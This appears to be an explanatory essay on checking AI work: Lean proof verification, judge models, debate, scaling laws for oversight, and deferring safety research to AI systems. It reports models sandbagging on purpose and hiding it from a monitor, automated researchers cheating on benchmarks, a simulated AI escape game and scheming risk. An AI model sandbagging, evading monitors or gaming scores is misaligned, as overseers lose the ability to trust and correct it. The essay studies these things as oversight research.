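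The next day the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, certified that the proof was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code on their own computers, and several checkers, written by different programmers in different programming languages, had accepted it. One of these checkers checked the full proof in under 28 minutes, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Meanwhile, mathematicians were still working through a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

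Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, a programming tool from the company whose model had helped find the proof. Ordinary programs checked whether the proof was valid. Anyone can rerun them without Claude, and many people did. Using Claude Code would be worrying if Claude itself had decided whether the proof was valid.

### Bugs, axioms and definitions

A kernel is software, so it can have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that AI models became very good at finding these bugs in 2026, which led to a short spike of discoveries in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Some people feared that an AI system might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner, who works on Lean, has not seen an AI system try this unless asked to.

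Running several checkers helps because two programmers are unlikely to make the same mistake. A public site now compares 36 checkers. Breitner also wrote con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. That proof needs checking too, and it assumes set theory. The regress of arbiters therefore ends here in an assumption that nearly all mathematicians already make.

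An author could also cheat by adding an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Anyone who adds the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom can "prove" it in one line. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and Sutherland found that Alpöge's theorems depend only on the three standard ones. Lean also flags any proof that uses the keyword "sorry", which marks a gap in the proof.

Definitions are harder to check. When Lean subtracts natural numbers, it stops at zero, so "3 − 5 = 0" is a theorem. Someone who reads the minus sign in the usual way will misunderstand what the kernel has accepted.

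### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Suppose the requirement that *a* and *b* be greater than 1 were mistakenly left out of the theorem about 8,051. The statement would still look like a claim that 8,051 is not prime, but 1 × 8,051 would now prove it. The same kind of proof would work for every prime number. The kernel would be correct to accept the proof, but the proof wouldn't show whether 8,051 is prime.

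Something similar happened with the Riemann hypothesis. In *MENTA v6*, González (2025) announced on a Lean forum that he had formalised a condition equivalent to the hypothesis without using "sorry". Within five minutes another user, Michael Rothgang, pointed to a line that González himself had labelled in a comment as a "stub", or placeholder, of the zeta function. A theorem about a placeholder proves nothing about the zeta function, even if the placeholder has the same name.

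People have to catch this kind of mistake by reading the statement and every definition it uses. They had done so for the Riemann hypothesis before the proof existed. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published a formal statement in their journal paper *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, so nobody could have worded it to suit Alpöge's proof. After he released the proof, volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two programs confirmed that his theorem matched it exactly.

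Reviewing a theorem's statement can take much less knowledge than following its proof. In October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Five physicists convened by OpenAI checked that the Lean version addressed the right problem, but they said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof, as Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports. Their judgement is still the weak point, because no program can check whether a formal statement captures what physicists mean by the theory.

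### When the written proof and the Lean proof differ

Even a correct Lean proof of the right theorem may not support the paper that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, using the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a bad proof based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The factorisation is wrong, since at x = 0 it equals −1 and the original expression equals 1. ChatGPT instead used the correct factorisation, (x + 1)(x − 1)², and returned a valid proof. Anyone who saw only that the Lean version had passed might have believed the bad argument.

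They found mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof too. At one point, the written version bounds a quantity using four more derivatives of a function than the quantity itself involves, but the closest result in the Lean code is weaker because it needs five. At another point, the two versions prove different bounds by different methods.

This doesn't show that either version is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. But a mathematician who uses the stronger estimate from the paper is relying on a step that the kernel never checked.

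Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem. That problem is to predict whether any given program will ever stop, and no program can solve it. Their result concerns every possible text, so experts can still compare one paper with its Lean version, though they found the work slow and delicate.

### Where the series of checks ends

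Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, sorts verification schemes by asking who or what supplies the standard that a check applies. The scale has six levels:

| Level | Source of the standard | What passing the check guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The language model's own word | Nothing |
| L1 | Fixed rules taken from the text of the problem | The output fits those rules |
| L2 | An independent source, such as a measurement | The answers checked are correct |
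| L3 | One property that a program can decide | No case of that property is missing |
| L4 | A proof system for a whole domain | Nothing in the domain is missing |
| L5 | A standard for every property | Impossible in general |

The difference between L2 and L3 matters when something may have been left out. Substituting 2 into x² = 4 confirms that 2 is a solution, but does not show that −2 is another. Similarly, if the pharmacist checks only the warnings she receives, she will not find any that are missing.

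If a language model writes the statements for a Lean-based system, Yin gives the system two grades, L4 for the kernel and L0 for the statements. On this view, if OpenAI's model wrote the formal statement for one of the 372 problems and nobody has reviewed it, the series of checks ends with the model itself. A second language model's approval would not raise the grade, because Yin counts a check as independent only if its errors are unrelated to those of the system under test. For the Riemann hypothesis, the final check is the kernels for the proof and number theorists for the statement. The scale has no obvious level for a statement that human experts have vetted, although expert review is the best check available here.

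*Grading the Graders* is a preprint by a single author, who classified 11 of the 17 papers it surveys from their abstracts alone. Its description of L4 also overstates what Lean can establish. A rejected proof does not show that a theorem is false, and Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent system of this kind can prove every truth of arithmetic. Asking where any checker's standard comes from is still useful.

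### Formal checks on what AI agents do

Some researchers want to use formal checking on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as booking travel. *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to break a user's request into small conditions and extract the relevant facts from the agent's record. A program called a solver then checks whether the facts satisfy the conditions. In the paper's example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800, with the hotel booking starting on the day the flight arrives. The agent books a flight for $450 that arrives on 16 March and a hotel for $300 from 15 March. The $750 total is within the budget, but the hotel booking fails the date condition because it starts a day early.

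On average, this method agreed with the reference verdicts 16.6% more often than language models that judged the whole record directly. When agents received the solver's feedback and tried again, their success rate rose from 70.7% to 99.8% over three rounds. However, the reference verdicts came from a majority vote of three language models, so these figures measure agreement with AI systems. Those models were also not independent of the test, since one did the judging in the main comparison and another was among the agents under test.

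Zhou and colleagues call the solver's results mathematical guarantees, but the guarantee covers only the logic. If the language model misreads the hotel date, or leaves out the condition about the arrival day, the solver will approve a bad trip. Small error rates add up, too. If a model has to extract 20 facts and gets each one right 99% of the time, with independent errors, it gets all of them right only about 82% of the time. (The method reduces this risk by having an ordinary program read some facts, such as prices, directly from the record.)

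Many rules also contain conditions that no program can settle. Suppose a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can check whether the deadline was met, but somebody has to judge whether a conflict is material. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, tested whether language models can tell these two kinds of condition apart. Four models each labelled 832 conditions from six collections, including the EU's AI Act and guidance from FINRA, which regulates American brokers.

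Rhodes measured agreement between models with kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was between 0.92 and 0.99 on clear cases but only between 0.20 and 0.50 on regulatory text. GPT-4o labeled 41 of the 231 regulatory conditions as ones a program could settle, while Llama-3.1-70B labeled 145 that way.

On a rulebook for an AI agent, the four models tended to label conditions that needed judgement as checkable by a program. GPT-4o mislabelled 71% of the 24 conditions that needed judgement, and even the model with the lowest rate mislabelled 29%. This error is more dangerous than the opposite one, because a system that treats a matter of judgement as settled will never refer it to a person. Even when all four models agreed that a program could check one of the agent's rules, they were right only 83% of the time.

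A language model supplied the correct labels for the real rules, which weakens the accuracy figures. The disagreement between models doesn't depend on those labels, and it was about as large on 53 FINRA rules that a person had sorted independently. Rhodes's remedy is to write the proposed check and test it. The check must use only data that the agent cannot alter, and its result must change when the relevant facts change but not when the record is merely reworded. This test removes most of the wrongly accepted rules, but it also rejects some that a program could have handled.

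A proof kernel comes closer than any other arbiter so far to being a fixed authority whose verdicts people can safely accept without assessing each one. It checks only whether a given term proves a given statement from given axioms, and anyone who doubts the result can run another checker. Few AI reports contain claims that exact. A hospital could use Lean to prove that its software warns about every pair of drugs in its interaction table, but whether the table includes every dangerous pair depends on what the drugs do to patients.

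## AI systems that judge other AI systems

Developers often have a second language model, called a judge model, assess an AI system's reports when a proof kernel cannot check them and people don't have time to. A judge model could go through all 726 of the pharmacist's warnings in minutes and give a verdict and a reason for each. Developers use such models to score chatbots, filter out unsafe answers and check whether agents have followed their rules.

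Speed is one reason to use a judge model. Another is that AI systems may become too capable for people to assess. Researchers working on scalable oversight look for ways that a weaker judge, human or machine, can supervise a stronger system.

Some of these proposals create a regress of arbiters on purpose. One is recursive reward modelling, which *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes. Models trained to predict human preferences give feedback to other models, which helps train more capable judges for the next round. Each round relies on the judges from the one before.

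The choice of judge also matters in everyday testing. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) cites a study in which a benchmark score changed when researchers replaced the judge model but kept the answers the same. The score therefore partly measures the judge, so the judge needs assessing too.

### How a debate works

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way for a weak judge to supervise strong systems. An opponent of equal ability has a reason to point out misleading claims that would go unchallenged if the judge heard from only one adviser. They hoped that two debaters both playing as well as possible would tell the truth. They also showed that, in theory, a judge limited to quick checks could settle much harder questions by judging a perfect debate than by reading one side's proof.

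Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories:

1. The judge receives a question and two possible answers, but not the story.
2. Two copies of a strong model can read the story. Each has to argue for a different answer.
3. They argue for three rounds, with up to 150 words each per round. They write at the same time and can see what both sides wrote in earlier rounds.
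4. They may quote the story, and a program marks the quotations that match the text.
5. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks an answer.

The researchers compared debate with two alternatives. In one, the judge had no help, and in the other, the judge could question a single adviser, who argued for a wrong answer half the time.

| Correct answers | Model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
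| No help | 48% | 60% |
| One adviser | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Model judges became more accurate when the researchers made debaters more persuasive, but less accurate when the researchers made a lone adviser more persuasive. This fits the hope that true claims are easier to defend than false ones when an opponent is present.

Two other arbiters helped make this result possible. One was the program that checked quotations, so the judge did not have to trust either debater about what the story said. The other was the group of people who supplied the correct answers after reading the stories without a time limit. The researchers kept only questions on which they had all agreed. A model judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate was still a poor substitute for looking at the evidence.

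Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine kinds of task, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Judges did better with debate than with a lone adviser on all of them. When the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, all but the weakest judge also did better with debate than with no help. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters and was only less able, debate helped a little or not at all. Tasks of this second kind are closer to the problem that scalable oversight is meant to solve, because a very capable system may reason better than its judge about facts they both have.

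In another test, the stronger model chose which side to argue. On questions about a hidden article, it chose correctly 88% of the time, and judges did better with it as a lone adviser than in a debate because they mostly agreed with it. Debate made judges much better at noticing when the model had chosen wrongly, but also made them doubt it more when it was right. This is the same trade-off as in the override condition, where checking a good system can introduce more errors than it corrects.

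### When the judge falls further behind

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how the chance of successful oversight falls as the gap in ability grows. They had models play four games in which one side tries to get past the other: a debate, a party game about finding a hidden killer, a search for deliberate flaws in computer code, and a simulated escape from an AI company. They gave each model an Elo rating, the kind of score chess players have, for each role. If the judge's rating is G and its opponent's is H, the judge wins with probability

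p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

A judge rated 400 points below its opponent wins about one game in eleven. Each model also had a general rating, a rough measure of its overall ability. In debate, models with higher general ratings were rated higher as judges but about the same as debaters. In the code task, general ability helped the model planting a flaw more than the model looking for it.

They then considered chains of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted judge of an even stronger one. When the strongest system was 400 points above the first judge in general ability, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game, 10.0% for the flawed code and 9.4% for the simulated escape. The chances were lower for stronger systems. Even the debate figure is discouraging, since a coin toss between two answers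 would be right half the time.

A longer chain doesn't always help, because every step has to succeed. Suppose a judge is 400 points less able than the system it must check but would still beat it half the time, because the game favours judges. Suppose also that each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. If the judge first checks a system halfway between them in ability, and that system then checks the target, each step succeeds 76% of the time, so both succeed 58% of the time. With two systems in between, the figure falls to 56%. If the game favoured neither side, the judge would win 9% of the time directly and 6% with one system in between.

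Engels and colleagues extrapolated these chances from curves fitted to games between now-old models. The models also had instructions to defeat their overseers, so the figures are of little use for assessing a system that makes honest mistakes. They are more relevant to a system that might try to deceive its judge.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

A panel of judge models helps only if its members make different mistakes. Suppose three judges are each wrong 10% of the time. All three are wrong together in 0.1% of cases (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) if their errors are independent, and in 10% if their errors coincide completely. Now suppose all three get the same 5% of cases wrong and their remaining errors are independent. They are then wrong together in just over 5% of cases, about 50 times as often as fully independent judges, even though each is still right 90% of the time.

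*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. The overlap was substantially higher for models from the same developer or with the same architecture, and it was also higher for more accurate models. Part of the reason may be that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, so good models tend to choose the same ones. Replacing every judge on a panel with a more accurate one may reduce each judge's errors but increase the overlap among those that remain.

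Similar mistakes can bias a single judge too. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found, according to Mahran, that a judge model gives higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble its own. If a hospital used a model closely related to its warning system as the judge, the system's score could therefore be too high, and the hospital couldn't tell from the score alone.

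Mixed panels help in some cases. Rhodes asked four models from three companies which rules a program can check. On regulatory text, the models were biased in different directions, and when all four said that a program could check a rule, they were right 97% of the time. But they agreed on only 21% of the rules that a program could in fact check, so a judge would still have to check most of the rules.

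On the AI agent's rulebook, the models shared a bias towards passing rules that needed judgement as ones a program could check. If their errors had been independent, we would expect all four to have wrongly passed only one or two of the same 24 rules (0.71 × 0.62 × 0.46 × 0.29 × 24 ≈ 1.4). All four wrongly passed the same seven, the most possible given that the most accurate model made only seven such errors. This is a small set of rules from a single agent, but it shows that using models from different companies doesn't guarantee different mistakes.

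### What a judge cannot tell apart

Mahran explains such shared blind spots with a theory about what judges can tell apart. Suppose the pharmacist's model warns about a drug that is dangerous for patients with failing kidneys, and consider four cases:

| | Healthy kidneys | Failing kidneys |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual dose** | Case 1 | Case 2 |
| **High dose** | Case 3 | Case 4 |

A judge that reads only the dose cannot tell case 1 from case 2, or case 3 from case 4. It must therefore make the same decision about the warning in case 1 as in case 2. If the warning is wrong in case 1 and right in case 2, the judge will be wrong about one of them, however carefully it reasons.

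Adding a second judge that also reads only the dose leaves the groups unchanged, even if the new judge comes from another company. But a judge that reads only the kidney results separates case 1 from case 2, and together the two judges can tell all four cases apart. Mahran proves that, in general, adding a judge lets the panel draw more distinctions if and only if the new judge separates at least one pair of cases that all the others confuse. A hospital can therefore improve a panel by adding a judge that is weaker overall but separates cases the others confuse.

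The argument also limits what a judge can establish about the system it tests. The judge that reads only the dose can show that a system can tell a usual dose from a high one, by checking that it responds suitably to each. A system that couldn't tell them apart would give the same response to both and fail. But the judge can't show whether the system also detects differences in kidney function, because a system that does could respond exactly as one that doesn't. Passing the test therefore puts a lower limit on what the system can tell apart but no upper limit.

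This matters most when developers want to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Mahran proves that no behavioural test can distinguish a weaker model from a perfect imitation of it. A test that treats failure as a sign of concealment would wrongly flag an honest weak model and miss a skilled concealer that appears as capable as the judge. Developers can also look for evidence outside the model's control, such as a log it cannot edit.

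An AI judge that cannot tell two cases apart cannot detect that blind spot itself, so finding it takes another judge that can tell them apart. The second judge will have blind spots of its own, and Mahran concludes that the regress has "no privileged end point".

The theory assumes that a judge always gives the same verdict on the same case. Real judge models also make random errors, and three judges that see the same things can outvote one another's. Adding a similar judge can therefore reduce errors, but only the random ones. Rhodes found a similar limit when he had a model read the same facts from a record five times. He hoped that its readings would vary more for rules that needed judgement, but the variation identified those rules no better than chance. Often the model made the same judgement every time. This is weak evidence, since only 20 rules reached the test. Repeated sampling does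 help to reveal wrong answers to factual questions.

The theory also doesn't address whether a judge uses the distinctions it can draw. A judge that reads every kidney result may still misunderstand what those results mean for the dose.

### Whether a tower of verifiers can certify itself

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no series of AI supervisors can end in a guarantee of safety. The argument rests on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Take any property of what programs do, as long as some programs have it and others don't. Rice proved that no program can examine every possible program and always decide correctly whether it has the property. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

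1. Safety is a property of this kind, because it concerns what a system does.
2. If a system can rewrite itself without restriction, no general method can tell in advance whether a safe version will be followed by another safe one.
3. A supervisor that can fully check such a system must be just as general, so nobody can guarantee that the supervisor will keep working correctly as it rewrites itself.
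4. Adding a supervisor for the supervisor raises the same problem one level up. A finite tower has an unverified system at the top, and an infinite one has no level that anyone can verify.

The third step is open to doubt. Gumbau Mezquita's result about the tower assumes supervisors that rewrite themselves, but a hospital can prevent its judge model from doing so by using one fixed version. A supervisor also doesn't need to work out everything a system might do if the system supplies a proof that a small kernel can check. Gumbau Mezquita objects that the system could then take only the safe actions for which it can find a short enough proof.

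Rice's theorem also concerns only methods that work for every program, so it leaves open whether someone could prove a particular program safe. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can in principle check any one fixed, finite system, though the search may take impossibly long.

Most users need much less than a guarantee for all time. The pharmacist's hospital might accept a judge that is wrong about no more than one drug warning in a hundred, which it can test by sampling. If a judge is wrong more than 1% of the time, the chance that it gets all of 300 randomly chosen cases right is less than 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Passing such a test is therefore good evidence that a judge's error rate is no more than 1%, whether or not anyone understands how it works.

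Gumbau Mezquita replies that a system could keep passing tests for ever if it behaved well on every case in the current test, behaved badly just beyond it, and moved its failures each time the test grew. But this works only if the test cases are known in advance. If the hospital freezes the version of the judge and then chooses cases at random, the judge's mistakes cannot be arranged to avoid those cases.

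Random testing can miss very rare failures. Testing for an error rate below one in a million in the same way would take about three million cases without a mistake. The undecidability argument is therefore more relevant to a powerful system that could cause a disaster by failing once than to a judge of routine drug warnings.

### Calibrating a judge on known answers

The main reply to the regress is that people can measure a judge model's error rates on questions with known answers. The hospital could run a judge on old warnings that laboratory tests have since confirmed or refuted. The checks then end with the laboratory results, so the hospital doesn't need another model to evaluate the judge.

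Even a mediocre judge can be useful once the hospital knows its error rates. Suppose it flags 60% of a system's wrong reports and 20% of its correct ones, like the checker in the override example. It then reviews a new system and flags 24% of its reports. If a share *e* of the reports is wrong,

0.6e + 0.2(1 − e) = 0.24,

so e is 10%. The hospital now has an estimate of the new system's accuracy and can decide whether to adopt a general rule of deferring to it. The same judge is a poor guide to individual reports, because three-quarters of those it flags are correct.

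The estimate will be wrong if the judge's error rates change. If the new system makes the same kinds of mistake as the judge, the judge might catch only 40% of them. It would then flag 22% of the reports, and the hospital would calculate an error rate of 5%, half the true figure. So the hospital needs to calibrate the judge separately for each system it will assess, and again when the judge or that system changes.

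Calibration can also provide a limited guarantee. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) applies conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods, to the oversight of AI agents. For example, suppose a judge scores how suspicious each report is, and a hospital has 99 reports that it knows to be wrong. The hospital ranks these by score and sets the alarm level at the fifth-lowest. If the next wrong report comes from the same source, it has a 5 in 100 chance of scoring below that level. This holds even for a bad judge, although a bad judge would also raise the alarm about many correct reports. The guarantee no longer holds if new errors differ from the old ones.

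Another model's verdicts are a poor substitute for known answers. Rhodes tried to identify rules that a program could check by writing a program for each and comparing its results with a reference judge's. As agreement on the first cases rose, agreement on later ones rose too, from about 30% to 77%. But the share of rules that a program could actually check moved up and down between 56% and 79%. Rhodes concludes that agreement with a judge "certifies nothing". This slightly overstates the result, since the share was highest where agreement was highest, but a program that copies the judge will also copy its mistakes.

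Judge models are hardest to calibrate on the tasks that most need them. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that scalable oversight is meant for tasks that people struggle to evaluate, so it is hard to verify that an oversight method works on them. Good results on other tasks may not carry over. Mahran cites a large comparison from 2026 in which a judge ranked near the top on one benchmark and far lower on another.

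Researchers partly avoid this problem by hiding known answers from the judge, as Khan and colleagues did with the stories. They can also plant errors and count how many the judge finds. But planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, and Engels and colleagues admit that the flaws in their code were often obvious to people.

A system that knows about its judge may also behave differently. In an experiment that Mahran describes, Chloe Li, Mary Phuong and Noah Siegel (2025) told models to do badly on tests on purpose. When the models succeeded, a monitor that read their reasoning and answers missed 2% to 6% of cases if the models didn't know about it, and 16% to 36% if they knew and tried to hide what they were doing. Testing the monitor only on models that didn't know about it would have greatly understated its error rate on models that knew and tried to evade it.

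Some questions have no answer key, such as unsolved problems given to research agents, or questions where only experts can recognise a good answer and the experts disagree. People can then calibrate a judge only on easier questions with known answers, and assume that it will do about as well on the harder ones. They can partly test that assumption by measuring how quickly the judge's accuracy falls as the known questions get harder, but they can't rule out a sudden drop on questions without known answers.

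## Handing AI safety research over to AI systems

Many questions in AI safety research have no answer key against which anyone could calibrate a judge. People may also be too slow to do this research themselves if AI advances quickly. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a February 2026 post by Ryan Greenblatt, considers handing the research over to AI systems. Redwood is a non-profit that studies how to use AI systems safely even when they may be untrustworthy.

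### Full and partial deference

Greenblatt uses "deferring to AIs" to mean letting them do virtually all the work of building better successors, managing outside dangers such as a reckless competitor, and deciding strategy. This goes further than Bostrom's principle that people should adopt a superior machine's opinions, because it also lets the machines act on those opinions.

People defer fully to AI systems when they trust the systems with everything and cannot contain them, which would leave people in serious trouble if the systems turned out to seek power for themselves. Both trust and containment come in degrees, so a company might defer only partially, keeping weak safeguards and letting AI systems decide in some areas that are hard to check while people do the work in others.

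A company can also defer task by task, which Greenblatt expects to matter well before full deference. It accepts the system's final output on some tasks, probably while still restricting what the system can do along the way, and keeps checking the rest. For example, it might accept a literature review without reading the papers, but have engineers inspect any code before it runs on the company's servers. This is still deference by general rule, applied to a narrow domain, because nobody assesses the individual literature review.

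Greenblatt expects checking to become infeasible because there will be too much work to check and some of it will be slow to verify. He imagines thousands to hundreds of thousands of copies of a system, each working at perhaps 50 times human speed for months. At that speed, ten thousand copies would do the work of 500,000 people. If checking took a tenth as long as doing the work, an AI company would need 50,000 checkers. A tenth may be optimistic for conceptually difficult research, since he thinks people might need many months or even years to verify a project that would have taken them several years. A company that waited for these checks would fall behind competitors that didn't wait.

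Anthropic has already met a mild version of this problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that human review became the bottleneck there as Claude wrote more of the code. Suppose a piece of software takes eight hours to write and two to review. If AI cuts the writing to 24 minutes, the total falls from ten hours to 2.4. Review then takes up 83% of the total, which gives the company a strong reason to review less.

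### What the systems would have to be like

Above all, the systems must not scheme, which means pretending to share their developers' aims in order to gain power later. The post mostly assumes that somebody deals separately with scheming and with other problems that would make tests misleading, such as sabotaged training data or a system that behaves differently because it knows it is being tested. This leaves out a lot, since Greenblatt thinks scheming probably accounts for most of the remaining risk for a careful developer with months to spare.

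The systems would also have to try hard at tasks that nobody can grade, allow people to correct them and shut them down, and stay this way through the equivalent of decades of human work. Greenblatt guesses that judgement as good as top human experts' would be enough. These experts disagree strongly about AI risk, but he thinks evidence will settle many of their disputes and that the systems could pursue several approaches at once.

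He would hand safety research over to systems only slightly more capable than the job requires, because he expects more capable systems to be harder to oversee and more likely to scheme undetected. Sextus Empiricus had the same worry about following the cleverest person.

The first systems would not need to be perfect if each generation made the next one safer and wiser. Greenblatt calls the range of starting points from which this would happen the "Basin of Good Deference". The outcome depends heavily on how risk changes between generations. Suppose, for illustration, that the first system has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. If every successor is equally risky, the chance that 20 generations all go well is about 36%. If each generation halves the risk, the chance stays above 90% however many generations follow. If each doubles it, the chance falls to 8% after five generations.

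People would struggle to check whether a system is making its successors safer. Greenblatt suggests several tests. Developers could remove a field that people know well, such as string theory, from a system's training data and see how much of it the system can work out. They could also ask it to reproduce an institute's unpublished research, or give it a trial project lasting a fifth as long as the real handover.

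A developer could also vary the quality of supervision, for instance by training a system using only checks that take an hour, then having experts spend a week grading its work. If the work was much worse in the parts that the hour-long checks could not assess, a system trained with week-long checks might fail in the same way on longer tasks. This gives some evidence about work that nobody can check, but it relies on the pattern continuing.

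### The case for waiting

Greenblatt thinks a rushed handover would pose "huge risks" and that buying more time would be much better. He expects the testing to be a mess if developers have only a few months, and much easier if slower progress or a coordinated pause gives them a few years. He is fairly confident that something like the basin exists but unsure how easy it is to reach, and he is very uncertain how to estimate the chance that a handover would go well. He tentatively puts the chance that well-prepared systems would manage the risks at over 90%, with a lead of about a month over outside dangers. That figure assumes the preparation worked, which is the hardest part to verify.

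Delaying a handover helps only if AI systems' capabilities stop growing in the meantime, or at least grow more slowly. Greenblatt worries that companies will postpone a handover because it sounds frightening, but continue to train more capable systems. A company might also hand over its research and then reject the systems' advice to slow down.

He would decide when to hand over by comparing the risks with those of the alternatives. He thinks it could make sense to defer even to systems that are probably scheming, if time were short enough. The comparison may support this, but it is a dangerous rule to give a company in a race, because the company would judge for itself how little time was left.

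In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because flawed human judgement lets their errors through. Training could make this worse. Suppose a system's research contains 100 errors, of which reviewers can see 70. Training on the reviewers' feedback removes 60 of those 70 and none of the other 30. The reviewers now find 86% fewer errors, but the total has fallen by only 60%, and they can't see 30 of the 40 that remain.

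Another objection is that experts disagree. Greenblatt suggests that systems could combine several experts' ways of reasoning, but experts rarely do this themselves. A researcher who thinks AI companies should stop doesn't usually average that view with that of a colleague who works for one. Someone would also have to choose how much weight each expert gets, and that person would become the arbiter.

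### Research that a benchmark can score

AI systems can already do some safety research well when a test can score the result. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and inventing facts, out of small language models. Five copies worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about 30 minutes, saw its score and tried again.

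Each score measured how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved on one benchmark:

closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before).

A model that improved from 40% to 70% would have closed half the gap to 100%. The researchers combined the scores from three to five benchmarks by taking their geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero. A method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would therefore score zero, although its ordinary average would be 33%. They also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

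The top-scoring method for each of the ten problems also improved results on a benchmark the automated researchers had never seen. These methods worked on larger models too and nearly always did better than no treatment in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

Twenty-eight experienced researchers proposed ideas for seven of the problems, and Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. Claude's result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and random error typically shifted each score by three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high on average.

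In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This is a small version of what Greenblatt hopes for, a system that improves its successor. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated safety audit, while the released model, which had Anthropic's full safety training, scored 72%. Sonnet had been trying to raise scores on this kind of audit, so the result is weaker evidence about problems the audit doesn't test for.

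The final arbiter in this research was a set of tests that people had chosen in advance. That works only for known problems. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure.

The automated researchers also cheated sometimes. A monitor and a later review by Opus 4.8 caught them cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these they resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, and in others they copied a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the methods that the researchers reported came from these attempts. But the 2.4% counts only the cheating that the checks caught, and the model that confirmed each case had also done the research, so the reviewer may have had the same blind spots as the automated researchers.

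### Research that only experts can judge

The same model did much worse on open-ended questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running the model the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from what a model expects. The agents had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and access to powerful chips. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as if for a conference.

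They rejected both, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering, run hundreds of experiments and started from ideas much like the authors' own. But they dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests and presented the failures as findings. One of the authors, Viet Nguyen, called it "a huge leap" to conclude from a few unsuccessful signals that no useful signal existed. The agents also stopped with more than half their budget unspent.

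The authors were unusually good judges because they had spent months on the same questions. Ordinary conference review is much less reliable. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. The authors may still have been biased by knowing that an AI system had written the papers, or by a preference for their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues published the authors' reviews so that other experts can form their own view.

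AI reviewers found many of the same faults. The agents' own reviewing program never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. One outside program did recommend accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its recommendation too much weight. When a review raised a serious problem, the agents usually added a caveat instead of changing their approach.

These reviews don't show that AI can judge research, because both papers were bad and a program that rejected everything would have done just as well. For the override condition, the study gives some evidence of how many bad papers the reviewers catch but none of how many good ones they would wrongly flag, which would have to be tested on good papers.

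Two papers are a very small sample, though a run with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar problems. Stronger models may do better. A harder problem for Greenblatt's proposal is that this kind of grading requires people who have already worked on the question. After a full handover, AI systems would work on questions that no person had spent months studying, and fewer people would have enough practice to judge the answers.

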